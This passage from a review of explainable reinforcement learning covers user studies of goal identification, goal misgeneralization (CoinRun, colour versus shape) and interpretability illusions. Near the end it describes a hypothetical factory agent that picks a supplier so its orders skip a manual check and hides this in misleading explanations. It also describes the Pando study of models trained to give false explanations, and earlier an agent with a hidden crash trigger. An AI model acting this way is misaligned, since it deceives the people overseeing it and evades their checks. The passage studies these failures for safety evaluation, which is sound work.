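Gyevnar and Towers had suggested asking people to pick an agent's goal from a list. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, did this with 100 participants and the game Ms. Pacman. They trained four agents in the same maze with different rewards:

- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each energy pill, and 1 for each ghost eaten while a pill has turned it blue.
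- **Survive:** half a point for each step the agent stays alive.
- **Lose a life:** minus half a point for each step the agent stays alive, so it does best by dying quickly.

The last goal tested whether people can recognize behavior that makes no sense to a human player.

Each participant answered 16 questions, four for each of four kinds of explanation. Each question showed one moment of a game with an explanation, and the participant chose one of the four goals. Afterward, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well each kind of explanation had helped them understand the goal.

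| Explanation | Correct goal (guessing: 25%) | People with at least 3 of 4 right | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did at a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 44 | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 9 | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating its next action | 28.7% | 8 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% | 5 | 3.23 |

About 5 people in 100 would get at least three of four questions right by guessing. The 44 people who did so with the videos had clearly learned something from them.

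An accurate explanation can fail to help people recognize an agent's goal. For example, "Pacman will go left" may be true, but agents that eat dots, hunt ghosts or run from ghosts all go left at times.

The videos' lead is harder to interpret, because people may have recognized the goal just by watching the agent play. A comparison group that watched ordinary recordings would have shown whether choosing a similar moment helped.

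### Which goals people confused

With the videos, accuracy ranged from 69.3% for the agent that ate pills and ghosts to 40.5% for the one that ate dots. People mistook the dot eater for the pill-and-ghost eater slightly more often than they recognized it (46 answers to 41). The two strategies overlap, since any agent that moves through the maze eats dots on the way.

After watching videos of the agent that was trying to die, people recognized its goal in 45 of 100 answers. In 28 they thought it was after pills and ghosts, perhaps because running at a ghost to die looks like hunting it, and in 21 they thought it was trying to survive. More than half the answers gave a sensible goal to a self-destructive agent.

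The reward forecasts did best on this agent, with 50.5% correct, compared with an average of about 30% for the other three. It was the only agent that expected negative rewards, so readers could get the answer from the minus sign alone. A harmful goal that earned positive rewards would not have given this clue.

With the sentences about the next action, people were most accurate on the agent that tried to survive, identifying its goal 46.5% of the time. But they chose "survive" in 36% of all their answers, so they would have been right about that agent 36% of the time if they had chosen it equally often for every agent. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to live or eat dots, though they say this needs more research.

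The saliency maps misled people consistently. For all four agents, the most common answer was wrong, and for the agent that was trying to die, it was "eat dots". A person can infer a goal from a map only if the objects they expect to matter for that goal are the ones the network relies on. Otherwise, the map leads many people to the same wrong answer.

### Confidence and felt understanding

People's confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right only when the explanations were videos. With the videos, 31% of "unconfident" answers and 60% of "very confident" answers were correct. With the sentences about the next action, people were confident or very confident in 220 of 400 answers, but only about 28% of those 220 were correct, as were 21% of the 48 "very confident" answers.

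Ratings of understanding didn't match accuracy either. People rated the sentences almost as highly as the videos, although they were right only about half as often with the sentences. They rated the reward forecasts lowest, although the forecasts led to the second-highest accuracy. A developer who used these ratings to choose between the sentences and the forecasts would pick the sentences, which were less informative.

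These participants had little time to learn, as half of them finished within about 14 minutes, including the instructions for four unfamiliar kinds of explanation. Some said they were confused, and the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions. Trained readers might do better, but the test was also easier than a real inspection because the right goal was always one of four options on the screen.

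### Picking out a flawed agent

A flaw may be easier to spot than a goal, because a reader only has to notice that one agent differs from another. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) trained two agents to play Space Invaders, in which a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at approaching aliens. They hid the ship from one agent, so it could not see its own position.

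The two agents earned almost the same score. The researchers had rejected more obvious defects. For example, when they covered half the screen, the agent stayed in the visible half.

Sixty people without expertise in machine learning played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent, and said which one they thought was malfunctioning. They then studied ten explanations for each agent and answered again. Each explanation showed a real screen, a changed screen on which the agent would take a different action, and a picture that highlighted the differences.

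For half the participants, a neural network generated the changed screens. The other half saw real screens from a record of 25 million. For each original screen, a program searched the recorded screens where the agent had taken a different action and picked the one that the agent's network represented most similarly to the original.

| | Generated screens (30 people) | Real screens (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
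| Picked the flawed agent before the explanations | 57% | 63% |
| Picked the flawed agent after the explanations | 90% | 47% |
| Also named the defect after the explanations | 60% | 17% |

Nobody in either group had identified the defect from the videos alone. The drop from 63% to 47% could be due to chance, but the gap between 90% and 47% is too large for that.

The generated screens for the flawed agent helped reveal its defect because aliens and other objects changed but the ship never moved, so a reader could conclude that the agent ignored the ship. The real screens often differed from the original in many ways at once, and sometimes the ship had moved too, which hid the defect.

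The experiment also gave people a lot of help. They knew that one agent was faulty, and they chose the defect from a list of four objects. Before answering again, they saw a chart of how often they had said each agent paid attention to each object. Olson and colleagues also used a special generator setting for the flawed agent to make the changes easier to see, which may account for part of the result.

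### Describing a strategy and choosing an agent

An agent can have an unwanted goal without ignoring any object. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) therefore compared the generator from the Space Invaders study with a newer one on three Pacman agents. One agent had learned from the normal game score, which gives the most points for blue ghosts. Another earned points only for power pills, and the third only for staying alive.

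Participants saw five moments from each agent's games, with or without a changed screen for each moment, and named up to two objects they thought mattered most to the agent. They earned one point per agent if they named the right object and no wrong one. Naming Pacman as well didn't lose them the point.

| What people saw | Average points out of 3 |
|---|---|
| Original moments only (30 people) | 0.80 |
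| With changed screens from the older generator (28 people) | 1.18 |
| With changed screens from the newer generator (23 people) | 1.65 |

The newer generator did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.001) and than the older generator (p = 0.038). These comparisons may overstate its advantage somewhat. Each group started with 30 people, and the researchers removed anyone who never looked at the changed screens, rushed, or wrote nonsense. They removed seven people from the newer generator's group and none from the group without explanations, which was not shown any changed screens.

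The best group earned only 55% of the possible points. Huber and colleagues mention two similar studies in which people earned 37% with saliency maps and 60% with explanations that split the expected reward into parts. The second method works only if developers design the agent and its reward to support it.

People then chose which of two agents should play for them, either to score the most points or to survive the longest. Neither kind of changed screen improved these choices. People who identified an agent's goal could still choose badly, because they also had to know what pursuing that goal would lead to in the game. For example, an aggressive agent can earn more points by eating blue ghosts than the agent that survives longest, but many people assume that the longest survivor will earn the most.

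As in the Ms. Pacman study, people's feelings were a poor guide to how well they understood the agents. Those who saw no changed screens were significantly more satisfied than those who saw changed screens from the older generator. The group that saw the newest generator's screens understood the agents best but was no more satisfied than either of the other groups.

### Finding planted mistakes and hidden triggers

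Most of these participants were amateurs, and people who build agents for a living may be better at finding faults. In *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) tested seven developers, including engineers and a professor. They replaced the agents' actions at ten moments in a driving simulator and in StarCraft II, and the developers looked for decisions that seemed wrong.

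The developers used LangXRL, a system that hides one object at a time and measures how much the agent's choice changes. It then fills in a template to produce explanations such as "I observed a pedestrian moving right, so I brake to avoid the pedestrian." For comparison, they used explanations from a model trained to imitate human ones.

In the driving task, the developers found 61 of the 70 planted mistakes (87.1%) with LangXRL, compared with 66.2% with the imitated explanations. (No whole number out of 70 gives 66.2%, so that figure must come from a slightly different count.) They also reported 33 other decisions as mistakes, and fellow practitioners agreed on 27 of them. Correcting everything the developers reported raised the agents' success rate from 20.6% to 62.3%.

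Several things besides the explanations could have produced LangXRL's high detection rate. LangXRL let people replay a run, look through the agent's earlier observations and edit them, while the other explanations were plain text. The study also had no condition without explanations, so it is unclear how many mistakes the developers would have found just by watching the agent.

Planted mistakes can also be easier to spot than wrong goals, because the network didn't choose the replaced actions and its explanation may conflict with them. One developer, for example, noticed that something had to be wrong if the system highlighted a unit's low health while the unit was attacking. When an agent pursues a wrong goal, its network does choose its actions, so an accurate explanation will fit them.

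*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) tested whether people could work out what triggers a fault in an agent. The agent drove normally on a simulated highway until it was in the second lane and directly above another car on the screen, then switched to a policy that tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning watched two clips of this, learned that the fault was trying to collide, and had to identify the trigger.

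Eight participants used ASQ-IT, which lets people search recordings by choosing from menus. They could search, for example, for clips that start in lane 1 behind a car and end in lane 4. The other five participants could page through 40 clips chosen by the HIGHLIGHTS program. Four of the eight ASQ-IT users gave the exact trigger as their final answer, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users.

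With so few people, this difference could easily be chance, but the two groups also worked differently. Six of the eight people with the search tool revised their first idea after testing it, compared with one of the five without it. Three of the five with the fixed clips thought of the exact trigger but then rejected it for a vaguer one. People with the fixed clips watched more on average (47 against 30), but they couldn't ask for the clips that would have confirmed or ruled out their ideas. One said that seeing 100 videos wouldn't help "because I need to refute."

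The two groups differed in whether they could look for evidence against an idea, not in the accuracy of what they saw, since both watched genuine recordings of the same agent. Without the two clips and the description of the fault, the students would also have had to suspect that a trigger existed. Few inspectors have such a hint when an agent has picked up its goal by accident.

### When the description is exact

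People might miss problems because an explanation is incomplete or wrong. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, ruled this out by giving people formal rules that defined exactly which plans a team of robots could follow. Some papers describe such rules as inherently easy for people to interpret. Siu and colleagues found 25 that made this kind of claim, and none had tested it on anyone but the authors.

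Their 62 participants looked at positions in a game of capture the flag. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red robots, which never moved. The rules for blue were in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold at certain times. For each set of rules, participants chose one of three answers:

- The rules are valid, because every plan they allow wins.
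- The rules are invalid, because no plan can satisfy them.
- The rules are invalid, because they allow a plan that loses.

In an invented example, the rules tell a robot to stay away from all red robots and reach the flag within 20 steps. A robot could obey them and win by taking the flag and carrying it home. The rules are still invalid, because a robot could also obey them by reaching the flag and stopping there, which doesn't win.

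Participants each judged 30 cases and were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing would have scored 33%, but half of the rule sets were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

People accepted the rules significantly more often than they rejected them, both when the rules were valid and when they allowed blue to lose. Accepting rules that allow a loss is dangerous because a safety check is meant to find such cases. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. To reject a set of rules, they would have had to search for a plan that obeyed the rules and still lost.

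Neither translating the symbols into English nor arranging the rules as a decision tree significantly improved accuracy, though people preferred the English version. People more familiar with formal methods scored slightly higher (a correlation of 0.28). But the 13 people who knew the field well were highly confident, and just as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier study of students and researchers who knew a related logic and found signs of the same tendency to approve.

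These rules described what is allowed as accurately as any surrogate could, so the failures were the readers'. Even if a rule-based explanation matched an agent's actions perfectly, a person would still have to work out whether any of the behavior it permits is harmful.

The difficulty seems to come from the question as well as the language. In a separate test of ASQ-IT, 40 people recruited online matched similar rules to clips or descriptions of behavior, and about 90% were right on four of the six questions. Checking whether one clip fits a rule is much easier than judging everything the rule allows. A computer can sometimes make the harder judgment. For example, a logic-checking program found the flaw in an extracted Pong tree, but someone still has to specify what counts as a failure.

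Capture the flag is only a game, and most participants had never checked rules like these before. Professionals would also face consequences for approving a bad system, and they would learn from past cases how often rules are invalid. But real robots need far longer rules than the ones in this study. Extra practice may not be enough. *STL*, a 2024 follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, tried active learning, and its subtitle calls the logic "still tricky" even when people show their work.

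### Do more faithful explanations help people find the problem?

Few studies measure both how well an explanation matches an agent and whether people use it to detect a problem. *GANterfactual-RL* comes close because it also tested how often an agent took the stated action when it received the changed screen. Shefin and colleagues scored their graph explanations for fidelity and asked people which of two agents was safer. Together with the Space Invaders results, this allows three comparisons:

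| Comparison | Match with the agent | People's success |
|---|---|---|
| Pacman strategies: newer against older generator | Stated action correct for 46–59% against 20–28% of screens | 1.65 against 1.18 points out of 3 |
| Flawed Space Invaders agent: older generator against real screens | Stated action correct for 17–18% of screens against all of them | 90% against 47% picked the flawed agent |
| Graphs of three agents with safety patches | Error in predicted risk of 33%, 48% and 63% | 70%, 90% and 83% picked the safer agent |

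The more accurate screens helped people more in the Pacman comparison but less in Space Invaders. There, the flawed agent took the stated action on only 17–18% of generated screens, yet those screens exposed its defect. The real screens all showed situations in which the agent had taken the stated action, though a few of those actions may have been random moves during recording. These screens left people confused. The 17–18% figure comes from Huber and colleagues, who tested the method on the same agents but not on the screens that participants saw.

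Both results make sense if an explanation's usefulness depends on whether it reveals the relevant difference. A generator can expose an agent that can't see its ship just by leaving the ship unchanged. To show that an agent is afraid of ghosts, it has to move the ghosts in ways that actually change the agent's choice, so its accuracy matters more.

The safety comparison is the weakest of the three. Thirty people compared each patched agent with an unpatched one while an attacker forced both into bad actions. The graphs matched only about a third of the patched agents' actions, but most people picked the safer agent. They had also seen videos in which the unpatched agent failed and the patched one succeeded, so many could have answered without the graphs.

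Evidence from separate studies is even less direct. SARFA often did best in one version of the test that uncovers an Atari screen piece by piece, but its maps came last when people had to name an agent's goal. The agents were different, so this is only a hint that the two kinds of score can diverge. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) measured both the accuracy of explanations and their effect on people, but its participants predicted the agent's next move instead of looking for faults.

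A direct test would show every group of readers the same agents, some flawed and some not, without telling them which are flawed. Each group would get explanations that match the agents to a different, known degree, except for one group that would see only recordings. Including agents without flaws would keep readers from scoring well by approving every agent.

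## Why can a high-scoring explanation miss a wrongly learned goal?

Readers can overlook a wrong goal that is plain in the evidence, but sometimes the evidence contains no sign of it. If an agent behaves in every test as it would with the intended goal, an explanation that names the intended goal fits every result, and even a perfect reader couldn't tell that it is false. The corridor agent is an invented example, and Langosco and colleagues built a real one.

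### An agent that ran past its coin

They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points and ends the run, and nothing else earns points. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels with different layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent learned to get there reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

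The training levels varied enough to teach the agent to run and jump in unfamiliar places, but the coin was always at the end, so the agent could succeed by learning either "get the coin" or "get to the end". When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, new agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test levels, and higher percentages increased this further.

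"Get to the end" could mean that the agent was heading right or that it was heading for the wall behind the coin. The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, so "it moves right" is the better description.

The agent had two parts, an actor that chose its actions and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, yet the actor made the agent run through it. An explanation based on an agent's reward estimates could therefore describe something that the agent's actions don't pursue. A visible coin made no clear difference to the estimates. Saliency maps of the critic marked the wall at least as strongly as the coin, but they couldn't rule out that the coin mattered a little.

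The coin may have influenced the actor slightly too. Even agents that had never seen a coin anywhere else collected it slightly more often than they would have hit an invisible one by accident.

### Color or shape?

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. The obvious explanation is that the agent had learned to look for a color rather than a shape.

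Ramanauskas and Şimşek examined this explanation by training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). The first 100 differed only in their random seed, a number that determined the network's initial settings and the training levels. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as before. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line.

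The way the agents received each picture may explain why an agent would care about shape only when the line is green. Each picture came as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and the green grid, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line with either. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents relying on the red grid went for the yellow gem, because a green line doesn't show up in that grid, and that agents relying on the green grid went for the line.

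To check this, they removed the background patterns and offered 100 new agents a red line and a green line. The agents split about evenly. Their preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how they chose between the yellow gem and the red line, so the color grid explains much, but not all, of that choice.

The explanation "it prefers color to shape" would have predicted most of the choices in the original test but failed for many agents once the line was green. The test separated the two explanations the researchers had in mind, but not a third they hadn't thought of. An explanation that is right for one agent can also be wrong for another trained the same way. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

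### The argument, premise by premise

These cases have a common structure:

1. In every training situation, two goals call for the same actions.
2. The agent takes those actions.
3. The score for an explanation is an average, over situations like those in training, of how well its predictions match the agent's actions.
4. Explanations that name either goal therefore make the same predictions and get the same score, which can be perfect.
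5. In some new situation, the two goals call for different actions, so at most one of the explanations can be right about what the agent does there.

An explanation can therefore score perfectly and still be wrong about the agent's goal. More runs of the same kind wouldn't help, because the two explanations would tie on those too. The agent's reward during training was an average over the same situations, so it couldn't distinguish the goals either, which is how the agent could learn the wrong one.

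Premise 1 usually has exceptions, but a few may make little difference. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly at the intended one. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and training can stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. They proved that if the share of distinguishing levels is at most ε, training could stop at a policy that pursues the wrong goal in every level.

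In practice, too, agents trained in the standard way kept the wrong goal in two of three maze games until about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the third game, 1% was enough to correct it. In one of the two games where the wrong goal persisted, the cheese was nearly always in the top left corner, and the mouse learned to go to the corner. If the cheese was somewhere else in 1% of levels, the explanation "the mouse goes to the cheese" would still have been right about the destination in about 99% of them.

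Premise 3 doesn't hold for every measure, since some tests change the agent's situation. But a new situation reveals a wrongly learned goal only if that goal and the intended one lead to different behavior there. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model from 2021, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknown values, and the model was supposed to ask the user for them. It then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, without having seen examples of either. Only expressions with no unknowns revealed the problem. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, the model first replied, "What's 6?" It had learned to ask at least one question before answering.

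### Many rewards fit the same behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward from its behavior, has the same problem, because many rewards can fit one behavior. Amin and Singh (2016) separate the reasons for this in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Some of them are mathematical. If every state earns the same reward, any behavior is optimal, and doubling all the rewards doesn't change what the agent should do.

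The more serious reason is that the agent may not have faced a choice that reveals its goal. In their example, an agent in a small maze always takes the shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y is also rewarding, though less so, and the agent passes through y whenever this doesn't lengthen the trip. Moving the walls can show which is true. If the agent stops at y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, then y must be rewarding too.

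Amin and Singh also measured how accurately an agent's rewards can be inferred from its behavior in a single environment. They used 10 × 10 grids in which one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even given the agent's complete policy, the best estimate of the rewards from any single maze was off by more than 5 points on at least one square.

Observing the agent for longer in the same environment doesn't solve this. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) notes that even perfect information about optimal behavior doesn't determine the reward. It also proves that, for agents whose training rewards some randomness in their actions, behavior in sufficiently different environments can reveal the reward up to a constant.

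An evaluator may not need to rule out every other goal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that uncertainty about the reward is harmless if all the plausible rewards lead to the same outcome in the intended use. For the corridor agent, it doesn't matter whether the goal is the coin or the right-hand end if nobody will ever move the coin.

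These proofs assume that the agent acts optimally or nearly optimally for one fixed reward. A trained network might not have such a reward, and the conflict between CoinRun's actor and critic suggests that some don't.

### How rare cases disappear in an average

A case that reveals a wrongly learned goal can have little effect on an explanation's score. Take the corridor agent, which always moves right five times, and suppose the coin is at the left end in a share p of the test runs. The explanation "It goes to the coin" predicts all five moves incorrectly in those runs and correctly in the others, so its agreement with the agent is 1 − p.

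The normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of a reader's possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If readers without the explanation guess at chance, their accuracy is 0.5. With it, they are right in a share 1 − p of cases, so NSG is (1 − p − 0.5)/0.5, or 1 − 2p. The chance of seeing at least one revealing run among n random ones is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Runs with the coin on the left | Agreement of "it goes to the coin" | NSG | Random runs needed for a 95% chance of a revealing one |
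|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 | No number is enough |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.998 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 0.98 | 299 |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 0.8 | 29 |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 0 | 5 |

The false explanation still gets an NSG of 0.8 when one counterfactual in ten shows it is false. That is more than twice the best overall score that Mayne and colleagues found for any language model, so it would look like an outstanding result. The score also depends on what readers assume beforehand. If they already expect the agent to go for the coin, they are right 90% of the time without the explanation, so its NSG is 0 and it would look useless instead of misleading.

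An evaluator can overlook a revealing run even when the tests include one. If one run out of 299 has the coin on the left, the explanation still gets 99.7% agreement, and an evaluator who looks only at the average could easily dismiss the shortfall as noise. One run in which someone deliberately puts the coin on the left would be more informative than hundreds of random ones. Evaluators can also report the score separately for each kind of situation, so that a complete failure in one of them stays visible.

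### Simplified models that match only on familiar data

The same thing can happen when researchers simplify a model to understand it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. The models represent each bracket as a list of numbers. The researchers reduced these lists to the few dimensions that varied most in the training data and checked whether the simplified models still made the same predictions.

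A simplified network with only four dimensions made nearly all the same predictions as the original network on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified one often gave different answers. Someone who studied only the simplified network would have underestimated how well the original handled new patterns.

The error can also go the other way. In another simplification, the network attended only to the bracket with the highest relevance score. It matched the original on every test except the one with deeper nesting than in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better. Errors in this direction are more dangerous for a safety check because the simplified network can hide the original's failures.

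Networks that predicted computer code showed a similar gap. Simplified versions agreed with the originals more often on Java, the training language, than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. For one component that seemed to copy words from earlier in the code, agreement on repeated words fell from 75% to as low as 61%. But deeper nesting in Java caused no visible gap, so unfamiliar data doesn't always reveal one. All these networks were small and made single predictions, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. Still, a decision tree fitted to an agent's recorded runs could also match the agent on those runs and differ from it in new situations.

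Later work has found the problem in newer methods. Dictionary-based explanations describe a language model's internal activity as a mix of learned features. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that when the input changes, such as to another language, those features may no longer match what the model is using. The paper's correction worked at least as well as relearning the features on the new data, but such a correction requires knowing what the new data will look like. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, still lists the fidelity of such stand-ins among the field's open problems.

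Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, showed that even without any simplification, networks that perform almost equally well on familiar data can follow different rules on new data. They trained 270 small networks to judge whether a string of brackets was valid. In training, a network could succeed either by checking that the brackets were properly nested or by checking only that there were as many opening brackets as closing ones. All 270 were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On strings with equal numbers of each bracket in the wrong order, such as "))((", some networks applied the nesting rule and others the counting rule. A few judged the string by its first bracket alone. They can't have been using that rule on the familiar strings, because it would have failed on half of the invalid ones.

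### Test where the goals disagree

The most direct remedy is to test the agent in situations where the candidate goals would lead to different actions, as Langosco and colleagues did with the permeable wall. Evaluators must know the candidate goals in advance, know what each one implies, and be able to create the situation. If the true goal isn't among the candidates, the test may only replace one wrong explanation with another, as with color and shape.

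An agent's training history can suggest candidate goals. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict behavior in new environments from the training process alone. Agents from over 100 training processes were each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and the method fitted their behavior well. But the method requires detailed knowledge of how the agent was trained, which outside evaluators often lack.

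Evaluators can also search for revealing situations without first guessing which wrong goal the agent learned. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this during training by looking for levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible reward and what the agent earns. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is far from the corner, so the search keeps finding such levels and the mouse trains on them. When the search program had access to the best possible reward and could edit levels, agents learned the intended goal in all three games, even when only 1 in 100,000 of the original levels distinguished it from the wrong one.

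However, the search depends on a good estimate of the best possible reward. In the most complex game, a version that estimated this from past runs did worse than standard training. If none of the original levels distinguished the intended goal from a wrongly learned one, the search worked only when its edits could create levels that did. The search also needs a reward that is correct in unusual situations, where designers are most likely to have made mistakes.

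The same search could test a finished agent, but high regret only shows that the agent is failing at the intended goal. Evaluators would still have to check whether the explanation predicted what the agent did instead.

### Show people unfamiliar behavior

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) tried to help people understand an agent better by showing it outside its usual surroundings. The agent had trained in one room of a four-room grid world and typically failed when it started in a different room. A second program steered it to places all over the grid and then let it continue by itself. Some participants watched videos of ten of these runs. Others watched ten ordinary training runs, chosen either at random or because the agent was unusually sure of its next action.

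In one task, people saw the agent in an unfamiliar room and picked its real behavior from three videos. In the other, they predicted whether it would reach its goal.

| Videos people had seen | Picked the real behavior (guessing: 33.3%) | Predicted success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random training runs | 4.0% | 63.2% |
| Moments when the agent was sure | 14.6% | 64.1% |
| Runs from unfamiliar places | 36.4% | 69.0% |

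The unfamiliar runs helped significantly on the first task but not on the second. Even on the first, people did barely better than chance, and each group had only ten people. The most striking result is that the ordinary videos badly misled people. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere, and nothing in the ordinary videos contradicted that assumption.

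Using this method requires a reasonable idea of which situations the agent will meet later and a program that can steer it there. Frost and colleagues wrote that program by hand, which was possible only because the grid was so simple. The agent must also be able to reach those situations through its own actions. No sequence of moves in the corridor puts the coin on the left, so the method would never reveal that agent's goal. People can also misread behavior that does reveal the goal. In the Ms. Pacman study, participants who watched videos of the agent named its goal correctly only about half the time.

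### Look inside the network

If two goals produce the same actions, the network's internal activity may still show which one the agent learned. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state didn't represent the coin. If so, the explanation "it goes to the coin" must be false, and we can learn this without moving the coin. But it is hard to be sure that a network doesn't represent something. Langosco and colleagues' agents collected the coin slightly more often than chance, which suggests that those agents detected it in some way.

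Finding a goal inside the network also doesn't prove that the agent is pursuing it. Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small programs that read information from a network's activity, on their language model agent. The probes recovered the agent's position, the location of the goal square and planned moves. But a network can contain information that doesn't drive the agent's choices, and researchers have to decide in advance what a probe should look for.

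*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that networks don't encode goals directly, because very different weights can serve the same goal. Researchers trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. The paper's conclusion is too strong for this experiment, because goals are especially hard to detect in raw weights, and probes of a network's activity do recover information related to goals.

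The bracket networks offer the best evidence that examining a network's internals can work. Li and colleagues used only familiar strings to identify components whose attention tracked whether brackets were properly nested. Networks with such components usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings.

Yet many of these components didn't help apply the rule. When the researchers disabled the attention patterns, networks with one type of component got worse at the nesting rule, but networks with the more common type got better. Disabling the patterns also lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, despite large effects on new ones. Disabling parts of a network on familiar data can therefore reveal little about which parts will matter on other data. Someone inspecting a single large agent would also lack the researchers' knowledge of both candidate rules and their hundreds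 of similar networks in which to check what the patterns predicted.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) presents a method that depends less on correlations happening to hold. Researchers first identify the internal steps that produce a language model's correct answers on familiar inputs, then check whether the same steps occur on new ones. If they don't, the answer is more likely to be wrong. This method requires knowing the steps for each task. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that different internal circuits can produce the same behavior, so finding one that fits doesn't show that the model uses it.

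An agent whose policy is a decision tree avoids this difficulty, because the tree is the whole mechanism. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes one that consistently reached its goal in a grid world with lava. Before changing the environment, the researchers could see from the tree that the agent hadn't learned the actual task. To see this, they needed to know only what the right rule would look like. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, which is strictly speaking a loss of skill rather than the competent pursuit of a wrong goal.

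## Does a high score mean that deception would be noticed?

A wrongly learned goal can go unnoticed simply because no test happens to reveal it. Deception adds another danger, because the agent's explanations may themselves create the false belief. Anyone who infers from a high faithfulness score that people would notice has to assume that:

- the explanations were accurate in the situations researchers tested,
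- they stay accurate when the agent has a reason to mislead,
- they contain the fact that would expose the deception, and
- the reader recognizes that fact for what it is.

A high score on ordinary cases does not rule out misleading explanations in rare ones. Suppose an agent orders parts for a factory and explains each order by price and delivery time. Readers can predict its ordinary orders well, so its explanations get a high score. Occasionally, though, it picks an expensive supplier because orders from that supplier skip a manual check. If it writes that the supplier was the cheapest, the explanation is false. If it writes that the parts will arrive on time, that may be true, but it leaves out the real reason. If it writes that the order needs no further approval, it discloses the relevant fact, but a busy manager may see only good news.

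### Honest and misleading explanations

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to follow hidden rules, to measure how much depends on whether a model explains itself honestly. Each model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car, using a rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. A third of the models learned to explain their answers with the true rule, and another third learned to give a false rule based on other facts. The rest were not trained to explain their answers.

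One language model then saw ten of a model's answers, with or without its explanations, and guessed the rule. A second language model used that guess to predict the answers to 90 new questions. The last column applies the formula for normalized simulatability gain (NSG) to the results:

| Explanations | Accuracy without them | Accuracy with them | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 73.0% | 81.8% | 33% |
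| Misleading | 75.0% | 73.1% | −8% |

The honest models' NSG is about as high as that of the leading language models Mayne and colleagues tested. An evaluator who measured only honest models would have had no warning of the result in the second row.

The drop from 75.0% to 73.1% could be due to chance, but the false explanations did influence the reader. It guessed the false facts more often than random guessing would (21.8% against 15.2%), even though it had ten real answers to check the explanations against. These models answered single questions, and they misled because researchers had trained them to, not in pursuit of a goal, so the experiment measures how false explanations affect a reader but not how often agents give them.

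### Monitorability

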